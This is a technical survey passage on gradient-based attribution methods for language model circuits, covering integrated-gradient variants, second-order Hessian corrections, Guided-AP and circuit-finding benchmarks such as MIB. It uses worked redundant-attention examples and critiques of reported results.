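where $x$ and $\tilde x$ are the embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts, and $m$ is the number of steps. With one step, this is ordinary edge attribution patching.

Blending the embeddings changes the queries and keys throughout the model, so the gradients include interactions between scores in the same row and between heads. But they only include interactions among scores that differ between the two prompts. If a head attends to two redundant words and the counterfactual prompt replaces only one, the other can keep the attention throughout the path, and the method then misses the redundancy.

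EAP-IG also loses completeness for internal components. It multiplies the total change in a component's output by an average gradient, and this product is exact only if the output changes in a straight line at a constant rate along the path. Attention scores usually don't, because each score is the product of a query and a key that both change. Suppose the two redundant scores both fall by 6 over the whole path, in proportion to the square of the distance along it. Even with infinitely many steps, multiplying 6 by the average gradient gives a fall of about 0.52 instead of the true 0.793.

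Miller and colleagues (2024) implemented another variant, which blends all components' outputs at once. Hanna and colleagues inferred from the code that it mixes each component's current output with its counterfactual output. The variant also moves all the scores together, but the current outputs in later layers already reflect the blending in earlier ones, so later layers may be much further along the path. On GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than this variant on five of six tasks.

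### Why EAP-IG works with so few steps

Hanna and colleagues used five steps and found that three would probably have been enough, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues recommended between 20 and 300. Averaging the gradients on the two original prompts, without any blended inputs, worked about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. This suggests that much of the benefit came from taking gradients at a second state of the model, and that an accurate integral mattered less. The comparison doesn't show whether the second state helped by revealing interactions or by avoiding flat regions for single components.

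On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects of patching single edges, higher than for edge attribution patching. But its errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the edges was less similar to the exact ranking. It did better mainly among the 50 or so most important edges.

One likely reason is that activation patching changes one edge while the rest of the model stays in its original state, whereas EAP-IG uses gradients from states in which the whole prompt has partly changed. A redundant edge can have almost no effect when patched alone but a large gradient along the EAP-IG path. Tests of a circuit's faithfulness change all the edges outside the circuit together, which is closer to what happens along that path.

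But this can't be the whole explanation. On indirect object identification, circuits built from exact single-edge effects recovered more than 80% of the model's performance, while circuits built with either gradient method levelled off at about 60%.

Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a patch moves the model's whole output distribution from the original. This divergence is at its minimum of zero on the original prompt, so its gradient there is also zero and ordinary attribution patching finds no effects. EAP-IG can still use this measure because the gradient isn't zero on the blended inputs.

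*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) still uses EAP-IG to find circuits for editing a model's knowledge, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes it as a remedy for locally flat gradients. Both present it as a solution to saturation, where a single component's gradient is nearly zero even though the component is important. Redundant attention scores also have near-zero gradients, but integrating along a path corrects this only if the path changes those scores together.

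### Scaling the attention weights

Another possible path bypasses the scores and works with the attention weights. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, scaled all the attention weights in a layer from zero up to their actual values. Their method, ATTATTR, gives each weight the attribution

$$\mathrm{Attr}_j = s_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j}(\alpha s)\, d\alpha .$$

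They approximated the integral with 20 steps. Halfway along the path, the weights in the redundant head are 0.2475, 0.2475 and 0.005, which sum to 0.5 rather than 1, so no queries and keys could produce them.

The path therefore contains no interactions between scores in the layer under study. If the value gradients are constant, the attributions equal those from a single gradient with respect to the weights. Averaging along the path changes the attributions only when later computations respond nonlinearly, and it can then include interactions between heads in the layer.

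The starting point of the path is also hard to interpret. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) notes that a reference state may not be neutral, since other heads and residual connections in a standard transformer remain active. In ATTATTR, by completeness, the attributions for a layer add up to the effect of switching off all its attention, and having no attention in a layer may be a very unusual state for the model.

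Hao and colleagues tested ATTATTR on BERT, a model that reads a whole text at once, by removing the heads with the lowest attributions. With 10% of the heads left, accuracy on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, was about 60%, compared with about 40% for a ranking based on single gradients. But ATTATTR scored each head by its largest attribution, while the other method used the size of the sum of the head's attributions, so integrating along a path may not be the only reason for the gain.

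A straight line between two actual rows of attention weights would avoid impossible states, because any blend of two rows that sum to one also sums to one. AtP*'s query correction estimates the effect of moving along such a line from a single gradient at its starting point. Averaging the value gradients along the line would also account for how later layers respond nonlinearly to the change in that head's attention.

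### Choosing a path that avoids flat regions

EAP-IG's straight path can still spend many of its steps in places where the output hardly changes. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, examined one edge in GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification and found gradients near zero over the first and last fifths of the path. They propose a path that adapts to the model. From the current activation $\gamma_k$, it takes a step that brings the model's output $G$ closer to its output at the counterfactual activation $\tilde u$:

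$$\gamma_{k+1} = \gamma_k - \frac{r_k}{\lVert r_k\rVert}, \qquad r_k = \nabla_{\gamma_k} \lVert G(\gamma_k) - G(\tilde u)\rVert^2 .$$

The method then averages the gradients at these points and multiplies by the total change in activation, as EAP-IG does. Zhang and colleagues tested it on six tasks with GPT-2 Small, and also on GPT-2 Medium and XL. They report that it improved circuit faithfulness over earlier gradient methods by up to 17.7%, the largest gain on any single dataset. Its circuits matched those that researchers had identified by hand as well as or better than the earlier methods' circuits did.

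The reason for the improvement is less clear, since flat regions alone are not a problem for integrated gradients. Any part of the path where the output doesn't change should contribute nothing. When we lower the two redundant scores by 12, the softmax is flat at both ends, but five evenly spaced steps still give an estimated fall of 1.004, compared with a true fall of 0.989. An adaptive path could use a limited number of steps more efficiently, but only if the calculation accounts for the distance and direction of each step.

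EAP-GP's formula multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line change, even though the path may bend and its points may cluster where the gradient is steep. If all the points fell where the redundant head responds most strongly, the formula would estimate that lowering both scores by 6 reduces the output by 1.5, which is more than the entire output. The path also need not end at the counterfactual activation, because each update has a length of one, however far apart the two activations are, and is chosen to match the model's output.

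The path formulas vary the activation of one sending component. If that component feeds a query, varying it can change a whole row of scores and reveal their interactions. But if it changes only one of two redundant keys, attention still shifts to the other position, and the method misses the joint effect of changing both.

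## Second-order corrections tested against exact interventions

Integrated gradients handles a large change by taking gradients at several points along it. We can also correct the estimate by measuring how fast the gradient is changing at the starting point. Zhang and Wang developed this correction for attribution patching and tested it against activation patching, one component at a time. The correction often makes the estimate for a single component much more accurate, but it leaves out the cross terms between components, which also contribute to a joint effect.

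### Adding the curvature

Let $\delta$ be the change in one component's activation, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the output $z$ with respect to that activation. The error of the first-order estimate is

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6}.$$

The first term comes from the curvature at the starting state. The remainder $\Phi$ arises because the curvature changes over the course of the perturbation, and $L_3$ bounds how fast it does so. Halving the perturbation divides the first term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight, so the correction works best for small perturbations.

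The correction needs only the Hessian-vector product (HVP) $H\delta$, not the full matrix $H$. One backward pass gives the gradient. The dot product of the gradient and $\delta$ is a single number, and differentiating that number in a second backward pass gives $H\delta$. The corrected estimate is the first-order estimate plus $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$.

For larger changes, Zhang and Wang split $\delta$ into $K$ equal steps and recompute both derivatives at the start of each one:

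$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla z\!\left(u+\tfrac{k}{K}\delta\right)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H\!\left(u+\tfrac{k}{K}\delta\right)\delta\right].$$

Here $u$ is the component's original activation. Making each step $K$ times shorter divides its remainder bound by $K^3$. There are $K$ steps, so the bound on the total error falls as $1/K^2$.

We can apply the same formula to several scores at once. In the redundant head with weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, lowering the first two scores by 6 reduces the output by 0.793. The estimated fall along this joint change is 0.234 with one step, 0.912 with two and 0.818 with five. If we lower only the first score, the estimate converges to that score's separate effect, a fall of 0.0098.

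The error also falls as $1/K^2$ without second derivatives if ordinary gradients are taken at the midpoints of $K$ equal steps. Ten such gradients take ten backward passes, the same number as five HVP steps. In this example, they predict a fall of 0.795, which is closer to the true value than the prediction from five HVP steps.

### Accuracy for one component at a time

Zhang and Wang tested models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they patched the outputs of attention heads and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct next token. The tasks were indirect object identification, factual completion, and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They corrupted the prompts by swapping the names in the first task and replacing one token with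 a random one in the other two.

Their main measure, top-5 relative error, concerns the five components with the largest exact effects. It averages the absolute errors of the estimates for these components and divides by the range of the exact effects. The table gives a selection of the results, in per cent:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One HVP step | Five HVP steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps | GIM |
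|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run | 30.56 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| Gemma-2 2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |
| Gemma-2 9B, factual | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | not run | 89.50 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 41.35 |

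Five steps removed more than four-fifths of the error on the first two tasks. On Pythia-410M, one step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang explain that the change was too large for a single quadratic approximation, so the correction overshot. Using several steps removed the added error, but the result was only a little better than attribution patching.

The factual results are harder to explain. By completeness, integrated gradients with enough steps should give a single component's exact effect, and the multi-step correction should converge to the same value. Yet on Gemma-2 2B, both methods leave an error of about 41%. On the Pythia task, the multi-step correction's error stops falling after about ten steps, and the error of integrated gradients rises from 17.26% with ten steps to 18.47% with 35.

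If two methods agree with each other but not with the exact effect, both have probably converged to some other quantity, perhaps because the estimates and the exact runs involve slightly different interventions. Whatever the cause, the remaining error is unlikely to be the Taylor remainder.

With equal compute, five Hessian-vector product (HVP) steps and ten steps of integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and HVP was slightly better on the other two. Zhang and Wang describe HVP as needing 3.5 times less compute on the Pythia task, but this compares it with the 35-step version of integrated gradients, which did worse than the ten-step version.

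The GPT-2 Greater-Than result also needs caution because the reported differences between the two methods contradict each other. The main table puts them almost ten percentage points apart, at 23.33% and 32.98%, but the paired comparison gives a difference of only 0.16 points. Pythia-410M has a similar discrepancy on the same task.

The gains were more consistent for typical components. One HVP step reduced the median error for attention heads by 72–90%, although that error was already only about 4–7%. For MLP neurons, the reduction was 56–67% when Zhang and Wang patched the input to the activation function, but only 2–7% when they patched its output, because most of the nonlinearity comes before that point.

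Better estimates did not always change the ranking of components much. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the rank correlation with the exact effects was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after it. But the correction improved the estimate and rank of one important head, the twelfth in the fifth layer, which detects repeated names. Its exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, while one HVP step estimated 0.404 and ranked it 12th.

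### A score for unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature to decide which estimates to correct. Their reliability score is the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. At a score of 1, the omitted curvature is as large as the estimate and could cancel it.

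On Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. The area under the ROC curve was 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Excluding the quarter of components with the smallest effects raised the area above 0.97. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, correcting only the components with scores above 0.1 gave 91% of the full improvement with 26% of the computation.

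This check can fail when attention scores are redundant. If we lower the first score in the redundant head by 6, the first-order estimate is a fall of 0.0297, and the second-order term is 0.0009. The resulting reliability score of 0.03 suggests a trustworthy estimate, but the estimate is three times the true separate effect and less than a twentieth of the joint effect.

The same score along the joint change is 2.9, a clear sign that the first-order estimate is unreliable. Redundancy shrinks the second derivatives, as the softmax formulas showed, but here it shrinks the first-order estimate by the same factor, so their ratio stays large. A high score doesn't prove redundancy, since a head with one dominant position gives the same ratio. It also doesn't correct the estimate, and one HVP step still predicts less than a third of the joint effect. But it would give an experimenter reason to use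 smaller steps or run the intervention.

### Downstream curvature and the results for GIM

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the later layers' response to a patch, and that AtP\* and GIM fall short because they correct only local nonlinearities. Their main evidence is the large gap between a neuron's own curvature and the curvature of the full network. When they used the neuron's own curvature as a correction, the error exceeded 750%, far worse than with no correction.

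This is a strong argument against that correction, but we can conclude less from it about the softmax. When we patch a head's output, that head has already applied its attention weights. The softmaxes that can still affect the result are in later layers, so they are part of the downstream response, and GIM changes the derivatives of all of them. The neuron comparison can't show how much of the downstream curvature comes from these softmaxes. One could find out by holding the later attention weights fixed and measuring the curvature again.

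GIM had a larger top-5 error than attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks where Zhang and Wang tested both. The exception was GPT-2 Greater-Than. On factual completion with Llama-3.1 8B, GIM's error was 71.35%, compared with 53.19% for attribution patching.

A smaller experiment in the same paper gives the opposite result. On 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, compared with 2.9% for AtP\* and 1.0% for HVP. It also reduced the error for neurons from 35.2% to 31.4%.

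The two experiments seem to use different measures. The 35.2% for attribution patching and 11.7% for HVP on neurons also appear in a table of median errors over all component-prompt pairs. The smaller experiment's errors therefore probably describe a typical component, whereas the top-5 error describes the most important ones. Pythia-410M has 384 heads, so the top five are about 1% of them. On factual completion with this model, attribution patching has a top-5 error of 68.65%, and GIM raises it to 75.07%. GIM could improve the estimates for most heads while worsening those for the few most important.

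GIM's error is partly one of scale. It enlarges some gradients at the softmax and halves others at products, so its output is not meant to equal the effect of patching one component. A uniform scale error would not change how the components rank, but GIM also ranked them less accurately than attribution patching did. Zhang and Wang counted how many of the 5, 10 or 20 heads with the largest true effects each method found on nine tasks. GIM found fewer than attribution patching in 26 of 27 comparisons, by up to 21.8 percentage points.

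These rankings use the exact effect of intervening on each component separately. A method that credits redundant components with their joint effect should disagree with such a ranking, so some of the loss of agreement could be intentional. The rankings can't be used to determine how much, because an inaccurate method would also disagree with them.

The implementation is also in doubt. Zhang and Wang write that they followed the public code, but they describe GIM as removing a self-repair term from the softmax gradient. TSG instead recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2. A separate table of rank correlations lists the same four figures for GIM and attribution patching on each of two tasks, including one where the top-5 overlap fell from 47.3% to 29.1%. This match is unlikely to be a coincidence and may be a copying error.

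### Cross terms between components

We can write the curvature of a joint change as a table with one row and one column per component. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in component $i$, and let $H_{ij}$ contain the mixed second derivatives for components $i$ and $j$. With $G_{ij} = \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j$, the second-order estimate of the joint effect is

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{joint}} = \sum_i \hat\Delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_i G_{ii} + \sum_{i<j} G_{ij}.$$

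The HVP correction for single components includes the diagonal entries $G_{ii}$. The interactions are in the remaining entries. (For components in different layers, the formula describes adding $\delta_i$ to whatever component $i$ computes, rather than fixing its output.)

Experiments with GPT-2 on the indirect-object task suggest that interactions can be large. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (*The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, 2026) measured interactions between pairs of heads ranging from −0.503 to +0.630 in logit difference. For comparison, the intact model's logit difference in the co-ablation experiments was 2.57.

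Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show that the effect measured by activation patching includes interactions between the patched component and others. Even an exact measurement of a component's separate effect therefore holds only for one state of the rest of the model.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examines all 45 pairs of heads in a ten-head GPT-2 circuit on the same task. Three heads had almost no effect when ablated alone but contributed substantially in pairs. One of them was the repeated-name head that ranked seventh in Zhang and Wang's experiment. The two results probably differ because one experiment replaced the head's output with an average and the other replaced it with the head's output on a prompt with swapped names.

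Measuring all the cross terms among $n$ components takes only $n$ Hessian-vector products (HVPs), although Zhang and Wang say it takes on the order of $n^2$. An HVP along component $i$'s change gives $H_{ji}\delta_i$ for every other component $j$, and multiplying each result by $\delta_j$ gives all of $i$'s cross terms. In GPT-2 Small, 144 HVPs would cover all 10,296 pairs of its 144 heads.

If we only want the total, one product is enough. Changing all the components together gives

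$$\tfrac12\sum_i\sum_j G_{ij} = \tfrac12\sum_i G_{ii} + \sum_{i<j}G_{ij},$$

which is the whole second-order correction to the joint effect. It doesn't show which pairs are responsible, and it is still accurate only for small changes unless we repeat it over several steps.

### Whether the fast version mixes in the cross terms

Zhang and Wang's appendix describes a batched calculation that includes all the components in one product and then reads off a value for each. If that product changes all the components together, the value for component $i$ is

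$$\tfrac12\sum_j G_{ij} = \tfrac12 G_{ii} + \tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}G_{ij}.$$

The term includes half of every interaction that involves the component, so it splits each pairwise interaction equally between its two components, as integrated gradients does for a joint path at second order. It is therefore no longer a correction to the component's separate effect.

In the redundant head, the difference is large:

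| Quantity for the first score, when lowered by 6 | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Exact separate effect | −0.0098 |
| Separate HVP estimate | −0.0288 |
| Estimate from one joint product | −0.117 |
| Half of the exact joint effect | −0.3965 |

The joint product makes the estimate about four times larger. This makes it a much less accurate estimate of the score's separate effect, but a better estimate of the score's share of the joint effect.

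It isn't clear which version produced the published accuracy results, but the timings suggest a shared product. For all the components of Pythia-410M, attribution patching took 0.8 seconds per prompt and HVP took 2.2 seconds, far too little time to compute a separate product for each head. Cross terms mixed in by a shared product could also explain why the top-5 errors stop falling as the number of steps grows.

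On the other hand, a shared product would probably not have reduced the median error for heads by 72–90%. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang and colleagues divided the square root of the sum of each head's squared cross terms by that head's own curvature in Qwen3-8B. The median ratio rose from 5.8 for a set of 32 heads to 77.2 for all 1,152. Cross terms that large would overwhelm a correction computed from a shared product unless they mostly cancelled. Zhang and Wang may therefore have used separate products to measure accuracy and a shared one to measure speed. For their later circuit tests, they specify "exact isolated-edge" scores.

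Each separate Hessian-vector product (HVP) requires another backward pass through the gradient calculation, while activation patching measures the exact effect with a single forward pass. Zhang and colleagues timed both on Gemma-2 9B, which has 14,336 MLP neurons per layer. Correcting 256 neurons with one HVP each took about 19 seconds per layer, while patching all 14,336 took between 53 and 125 seconds, depending on the task. Per neuron, the correction took 8–19 times as long as measuring the exact effect.

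So the HVP correction saves time over activation patching only if many components share a product, which is also what brings in the cross terms. We can remove them on average by giving each component's change a random sign $r_i$, either +1 or −1. The value for component $i$ is then

$$r_i\sum_j G_{ij}r_j = G_{ii} + \sum_{j\ne i}G_{ij}r_ir_j.$$

The last sum averages to zero over many random choices, but it adds noise to each one. With a ratio of 77.2, we would need $77.2^2$, or about 6,000, products to make the noise as small as the quantity we want. Computing the diagonal entries one by one for all 1,152 heads would take fewer products.

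### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee introduced Integrated Hessians in 2021 to measure interactions between input features. It applies integrated gradients twice: first to the output, and then to each of the resulting attributions. For two attention scores that change by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the interaction is

$$\Gamma_{12} = \delta_1\delta_2\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 z}{\partial a_1\partial a_2}(a+\alpha\beta\delta)\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

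$\Gamma_{21}$ has the same value, and the two add up to the total for the pair. When we lower both scores in the redundant head by 6, this total is about −0.75, and the exact interaction is −0.773. The estimate is close because the method's path passes through states where both scores have fallen and the cross derivative is large.

Integrated Hessians can underestimate interactions. If the output is the product of two quantities that both start at zero, the whole effect is an interaction, but Integrated Hessians attributes only half of it to the interaction and divides the rest between the two quantities' separate terms.

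Zhang and Wang instead tested it as a correction for separate effects. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, its error was 10.15%, compared with 2.97% for five Hessian-vector product (HVP) steps. Across the three tasks they examined most closely, its error was 3.8–7.2 percentage points higher than the multi-step method's. They explain that when curvature is constant, the factor $\alpha\beta$ averages to one quarter, while a Taylor correction needs one half.

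The explanation applies if we add only the second-derivative integral to the gradient at the starting point. In the original definition, a component's own term also includes the average gradient along the path. That average supplies the missing quarter, so the full method gives the exact effect for a single component. The poor result therefore seems to come from how Zhang and Wang combined the terms, and it is not evidence of how well the method measures interactions.

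### HETA

Researchers have also added second derivatives to methods that score input tokens. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give token $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

$M_i$ follows attention from the token to the position where the model makes its prediction, and accounts for the size of the value vectors. $S_i$ measures curvature with respect to the token's embedding. $I_i$ measures how much masking the token changes the predicted distribution. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight $S_i$ and $I_i$.

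Pramanik and colleagues say that the curvature term captures interactions, but it can include only those between components of a single token's embedding. The formula for $S_i$ changes only token $i$'s embedding and keeps only the part of the result that belongs to that token, so second derivatives between different tokens drop out.

Suppose the output is an OR gate, $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, where each $x$ is 1 if its token is present and 0 if it is masked. The second derivative with respect to either token alone is zero, so both curvature scores are zero. With both tokens present, masking one leaves the output at 1, so both masking scores are also zero. HETA would therefore give each token a score of zero, although masking both changes the output from 1 to 0.

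Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on 2,000 passages that each combine an irrelevant story segment with a science segment containing the answer to a question. Their measure subtracts the attribution on important story tokens from the attribution on important science tokens. Across four language models, HETA scored 4.25–5.10, and the next best method, ReAgent, scored 3.35–3.78. Integrated gradients had negative scores.

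The scale of these scores is puzzling, because Pramanik and colleagues say they normalise the attributions in each passage to sum to one, which would cap HETA's score at 1. They may have rescaled the results. Either way, this test checks whether a method identifies the right part of a passage, not whether it predicts the effect of removing several tokens.

### Learning corrections from a few exact measurements

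Guided-AP, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in October 2026, patches a small sample of components exactly and uses the errors in their first-order estimates to correct the estimates for the rest, without computing second derivatives. This works when many estimates are wrong in the same direction.

For a single prompt, Guided-AP makes 256 exact measurements per layer. It uses 64 on a representative sample, with equal numbers from eight groups ranked by estimated effect. It then adds the median error in this sample to every estimate it hasn't checked. The other 192 measurements replace the largest remaining estimates with exact effects.

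On Gemma-2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with spending the same time on exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates. The reductions were 11–24% on Qwen3-14B and 14–18% on Qwen3-32B. The sample must be representative, because the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings when Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the 256 largest estimates instead.

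They compared Guided-AP with other corrections for MLP neurons in Gemma-2 9B. The table gives the results for indirect object identification, with the error as a share of the total size of the exact effects:

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact checks of the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| One HVP step for 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
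| Five HVP steps for 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0 | 125.24 |

Five HVP steps for 256 neurons took longer than patching the whole layer exactly. The HVP methods also left the other 14,080 estimates uncorrected, whereas Guided-AP shifted almost all of them. But attribution patching was already accurate here, so even a large relative improvement was small in absolute terms.

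Guided-AP can also use errors measured on earlier prompts to correct later estimates. If a component's estimate is usually too low by a similar amount, the method adds the average error to its estimates on later prompts. This reduced the error in average effects for factual completion by 75–79% in two models, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. But it increased the error by 52% for indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the components and prompts they chose to measure were not representative.

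None of these measurements can detect an interaction, because each patches only one component. For redundant components, as in the three-position head, replacing first-order estimates with the exact effect of patching each component separately can make the estimate of the joint effect worse. Patching both components in one exact run would reveal the error. This would take one forward pass, just as patching a single component does, but the experimenter would have to choose which pair to patch.

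## Benchmark tests on circuits and input tokens

In benchmark tests, researchers usually rank components by the attributions of the method under test, intervene together on all those above or below a cutoff, and measure the effect on the output. Redundancy between components therefore affects the results, which it could not do when researchers patched one component at a time. But the scores depend only on the order of the attributions. Multiplying every estimate by ten would not change them, so a method can score well without predicting the size of any joint effect.

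### The circuit track and its two scores

In *MIB* (2025), Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has a track for comparing methods of finding circuits. The track covers twelve combinations of model and task. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and the tasks include indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

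A method first ranks a model's components, or the edges between them. The test keeps the top-ranked share $p$ and patches all the rest with activations from a counterfactual prompt. Let $z(p)$ be the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers in the patched model. The faithfulness of the circuit is

$$f(p) = \frac{z(p) - z(0)}{z(1) - z(0)} .$$

A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully patched model, and 1 means that it matches the intact model. Two scores summarise the curve over all circuit sizes:

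$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(p)\,dp, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(p)|\,dp .$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Both are estimated from the faithfulness at ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the components.

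CPR can exceed 1 because some components reduce the logit difference. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4, with 6 from helpful heads and −2 from heads that suppress the right answer. If the fully patched model has a difference of 0, a circuit with only the helpful heads has a faithfulness of $6/4 = 1.5$. This overshoot improves the circuit's CPR score but worsens its CMD score.

Both scores also depend mostly on large circuits. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that the ten circuit sizes are spaced logarithmically, while the area is computed on a linear scale. With the trapezoidal rule, the circuit that keeps half of the components has 40% of the weight in the CPR, and the circuits that keep 1% or less together have 1.4%. Even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because the full model always has a faithfulness of 1.

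### GIM's circuit scores

Edin and colleagues report an average CPR of 2.13 for GIM, 1.56 for EAP-IG (the version of integrated gradients that blends the input embeddings), and 0.93 for edge attribution patching. GIM and EAP-IG tied at 0.07 on CMD.

GIM's two scores must come from different rankings of components, and so from different circuits. A curve with an area of 2.13 lies 1.13 above 1 on average, so its CMD must be at least 1.13. The obvious explanation is that CPR ranks components by their signed attributions, which puts suppressing components last, while CMD ranks them by the absolute size of their attributions. This would fit the description by Mueller and colleagues, who intend CMD to favour methods that find any component with a strong effect, including a negative one. GIM would then be better than EAP-IG at identifying the components that push towards the right answer, but it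 has no measurable advantage in finding circuits that behave like the model.

Edin and colleagues object to CMD as a measure, and it does have a serious weakness, since it barely distinguishes between good methods. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they contained 10% of the components, and then matched the model perfectly, would have a CMD of 0.07, the same as GIM's. Two methods could tie at this level and still differ greatly on small circuits, which are the ones researchers most want to find.

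This is a reason to distrust the tie, but not to prefer CPR, which gives small circuits the same small weight. CPR also has an overshoot problem. An average of 2.13 requires circuits smaller than the full model to produce about two and a half times the full model's logit difference. Such circuits show which components help with the task, but leave out whatever normally counteracts them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding circuits that make a model perform well, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm behind a behaviour. By that standard, a researcher studying what happens when components interact should not ignore CMD.

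Papers report different scores, so methods are hard to compare across them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, tests RelP on the same track and reports CMD.

In the 2025 version of the GIM paper, Edin and colleagues instead tested circuits one layer at a time, replacing the layer's most or least important representations with the layer's average. On Llama-3.2 1B, GIM clearly beat attribution patching, integrated gradients and the partial version of AtP\* in the early layers, while integrated gradients was slightly better in the middle and late ones. GIM's advantage in the early layers could come from its softmax correction, since early components can act through the attention scores of many later layers. It could equally well come from GIM's other two rules, whose effects also accumulate over those layers.

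### Newer results on the benchmark

Several methods have since scored higher. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes an ensemble that was the best entry on the shared-task leaderboard in 2025 by both CPR and CMD. The ensemble combines edge pruning, a method that learns which edges a model can do without, with three methods based on edge attribution patching.

By September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) led the official leaderboard with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. GIM's average of 2.13 is higher than the runner-up's, so either GIM was not on the leaderboard or its average covers different test examples. Arora and colleagues also ran GIM and other gradient and masking methods on the public test set, and MAttr had a significantly higher CPR than every baseline.

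MAttr learns its ranking. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size $k$, gives every component a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weights sum to $k$, and mixes each component's normal and counterfactual activations in that proportion. It then adjusts the scores that determine the weights to preserve the model's answer. Many components are partly patched at the same time, so the gradients reflect their joint behaviour. Arora and colleagues prove that, on average, a single step of plain gradient descent would give a form of integrated gradients. Further steps let MAttr adjust the scores based on how well the current ranking works.

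In their comparison of component rankings, MAttr ranked MLPs differently from the weaker gradient methods but ranked attention heads similarly. AttnLRP's rankings agreed fairly well with MAttr's, even though AttnLRP keeps the ordinary softmax gradient. Better treatment of MLPs may therefore explain more of the differences on this benchmark than better treatment of attention scores. GIM also changes the gradients in gated MLPs, so part of its gain in CPR could come from that change.

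MAttr's lead depends heavily on the choice of score. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measured CMD on MAttr's published circuits for the twelve combinations of model and task. Their results imply an average of about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for their own method, JuntaLearner. Most of MAttr's advantage in CPR came from overshoot. (These averages aren't comparable with GIM's 0.07, which must come from a ranking other than the one behind its CPR.)

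JuntaLearner looks for sets of components that do the most damage when patched together. It starts with large sets, in which a component and its backup are likely to appear together, and gradually moves to smaller ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested it on the attention heads of three models, using five tasks. They removed the top-ranked heads together and scored how much of the behaviour disappeared, giving more weight to small sets:

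| Ranking method | Average removal score |
|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 |
| Exact effect of patching each head alone | 0.64 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 |
| MAttr | 0.55 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 |

The exact and gradient-based rankings in the table use signed effects. Exact single-head effects did almost as well as JuntaLearner, which is designed around joint effects, and ordinary edge attribution patching did better than integrated gradients. Ranking by absolute size instead lowered edge attribution patching's score from 0.56 to 0.39, a larger change than either of those differences. Estimates that ignore interactions can evidently rank whole heads well, but interactions still matter, because JuntaLearner did worse when its training used only single heads. JuntaLearner's more practical advantage was speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1 8B, where it took about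 15 minutes and exact patching took 97.

### Removing input tokens

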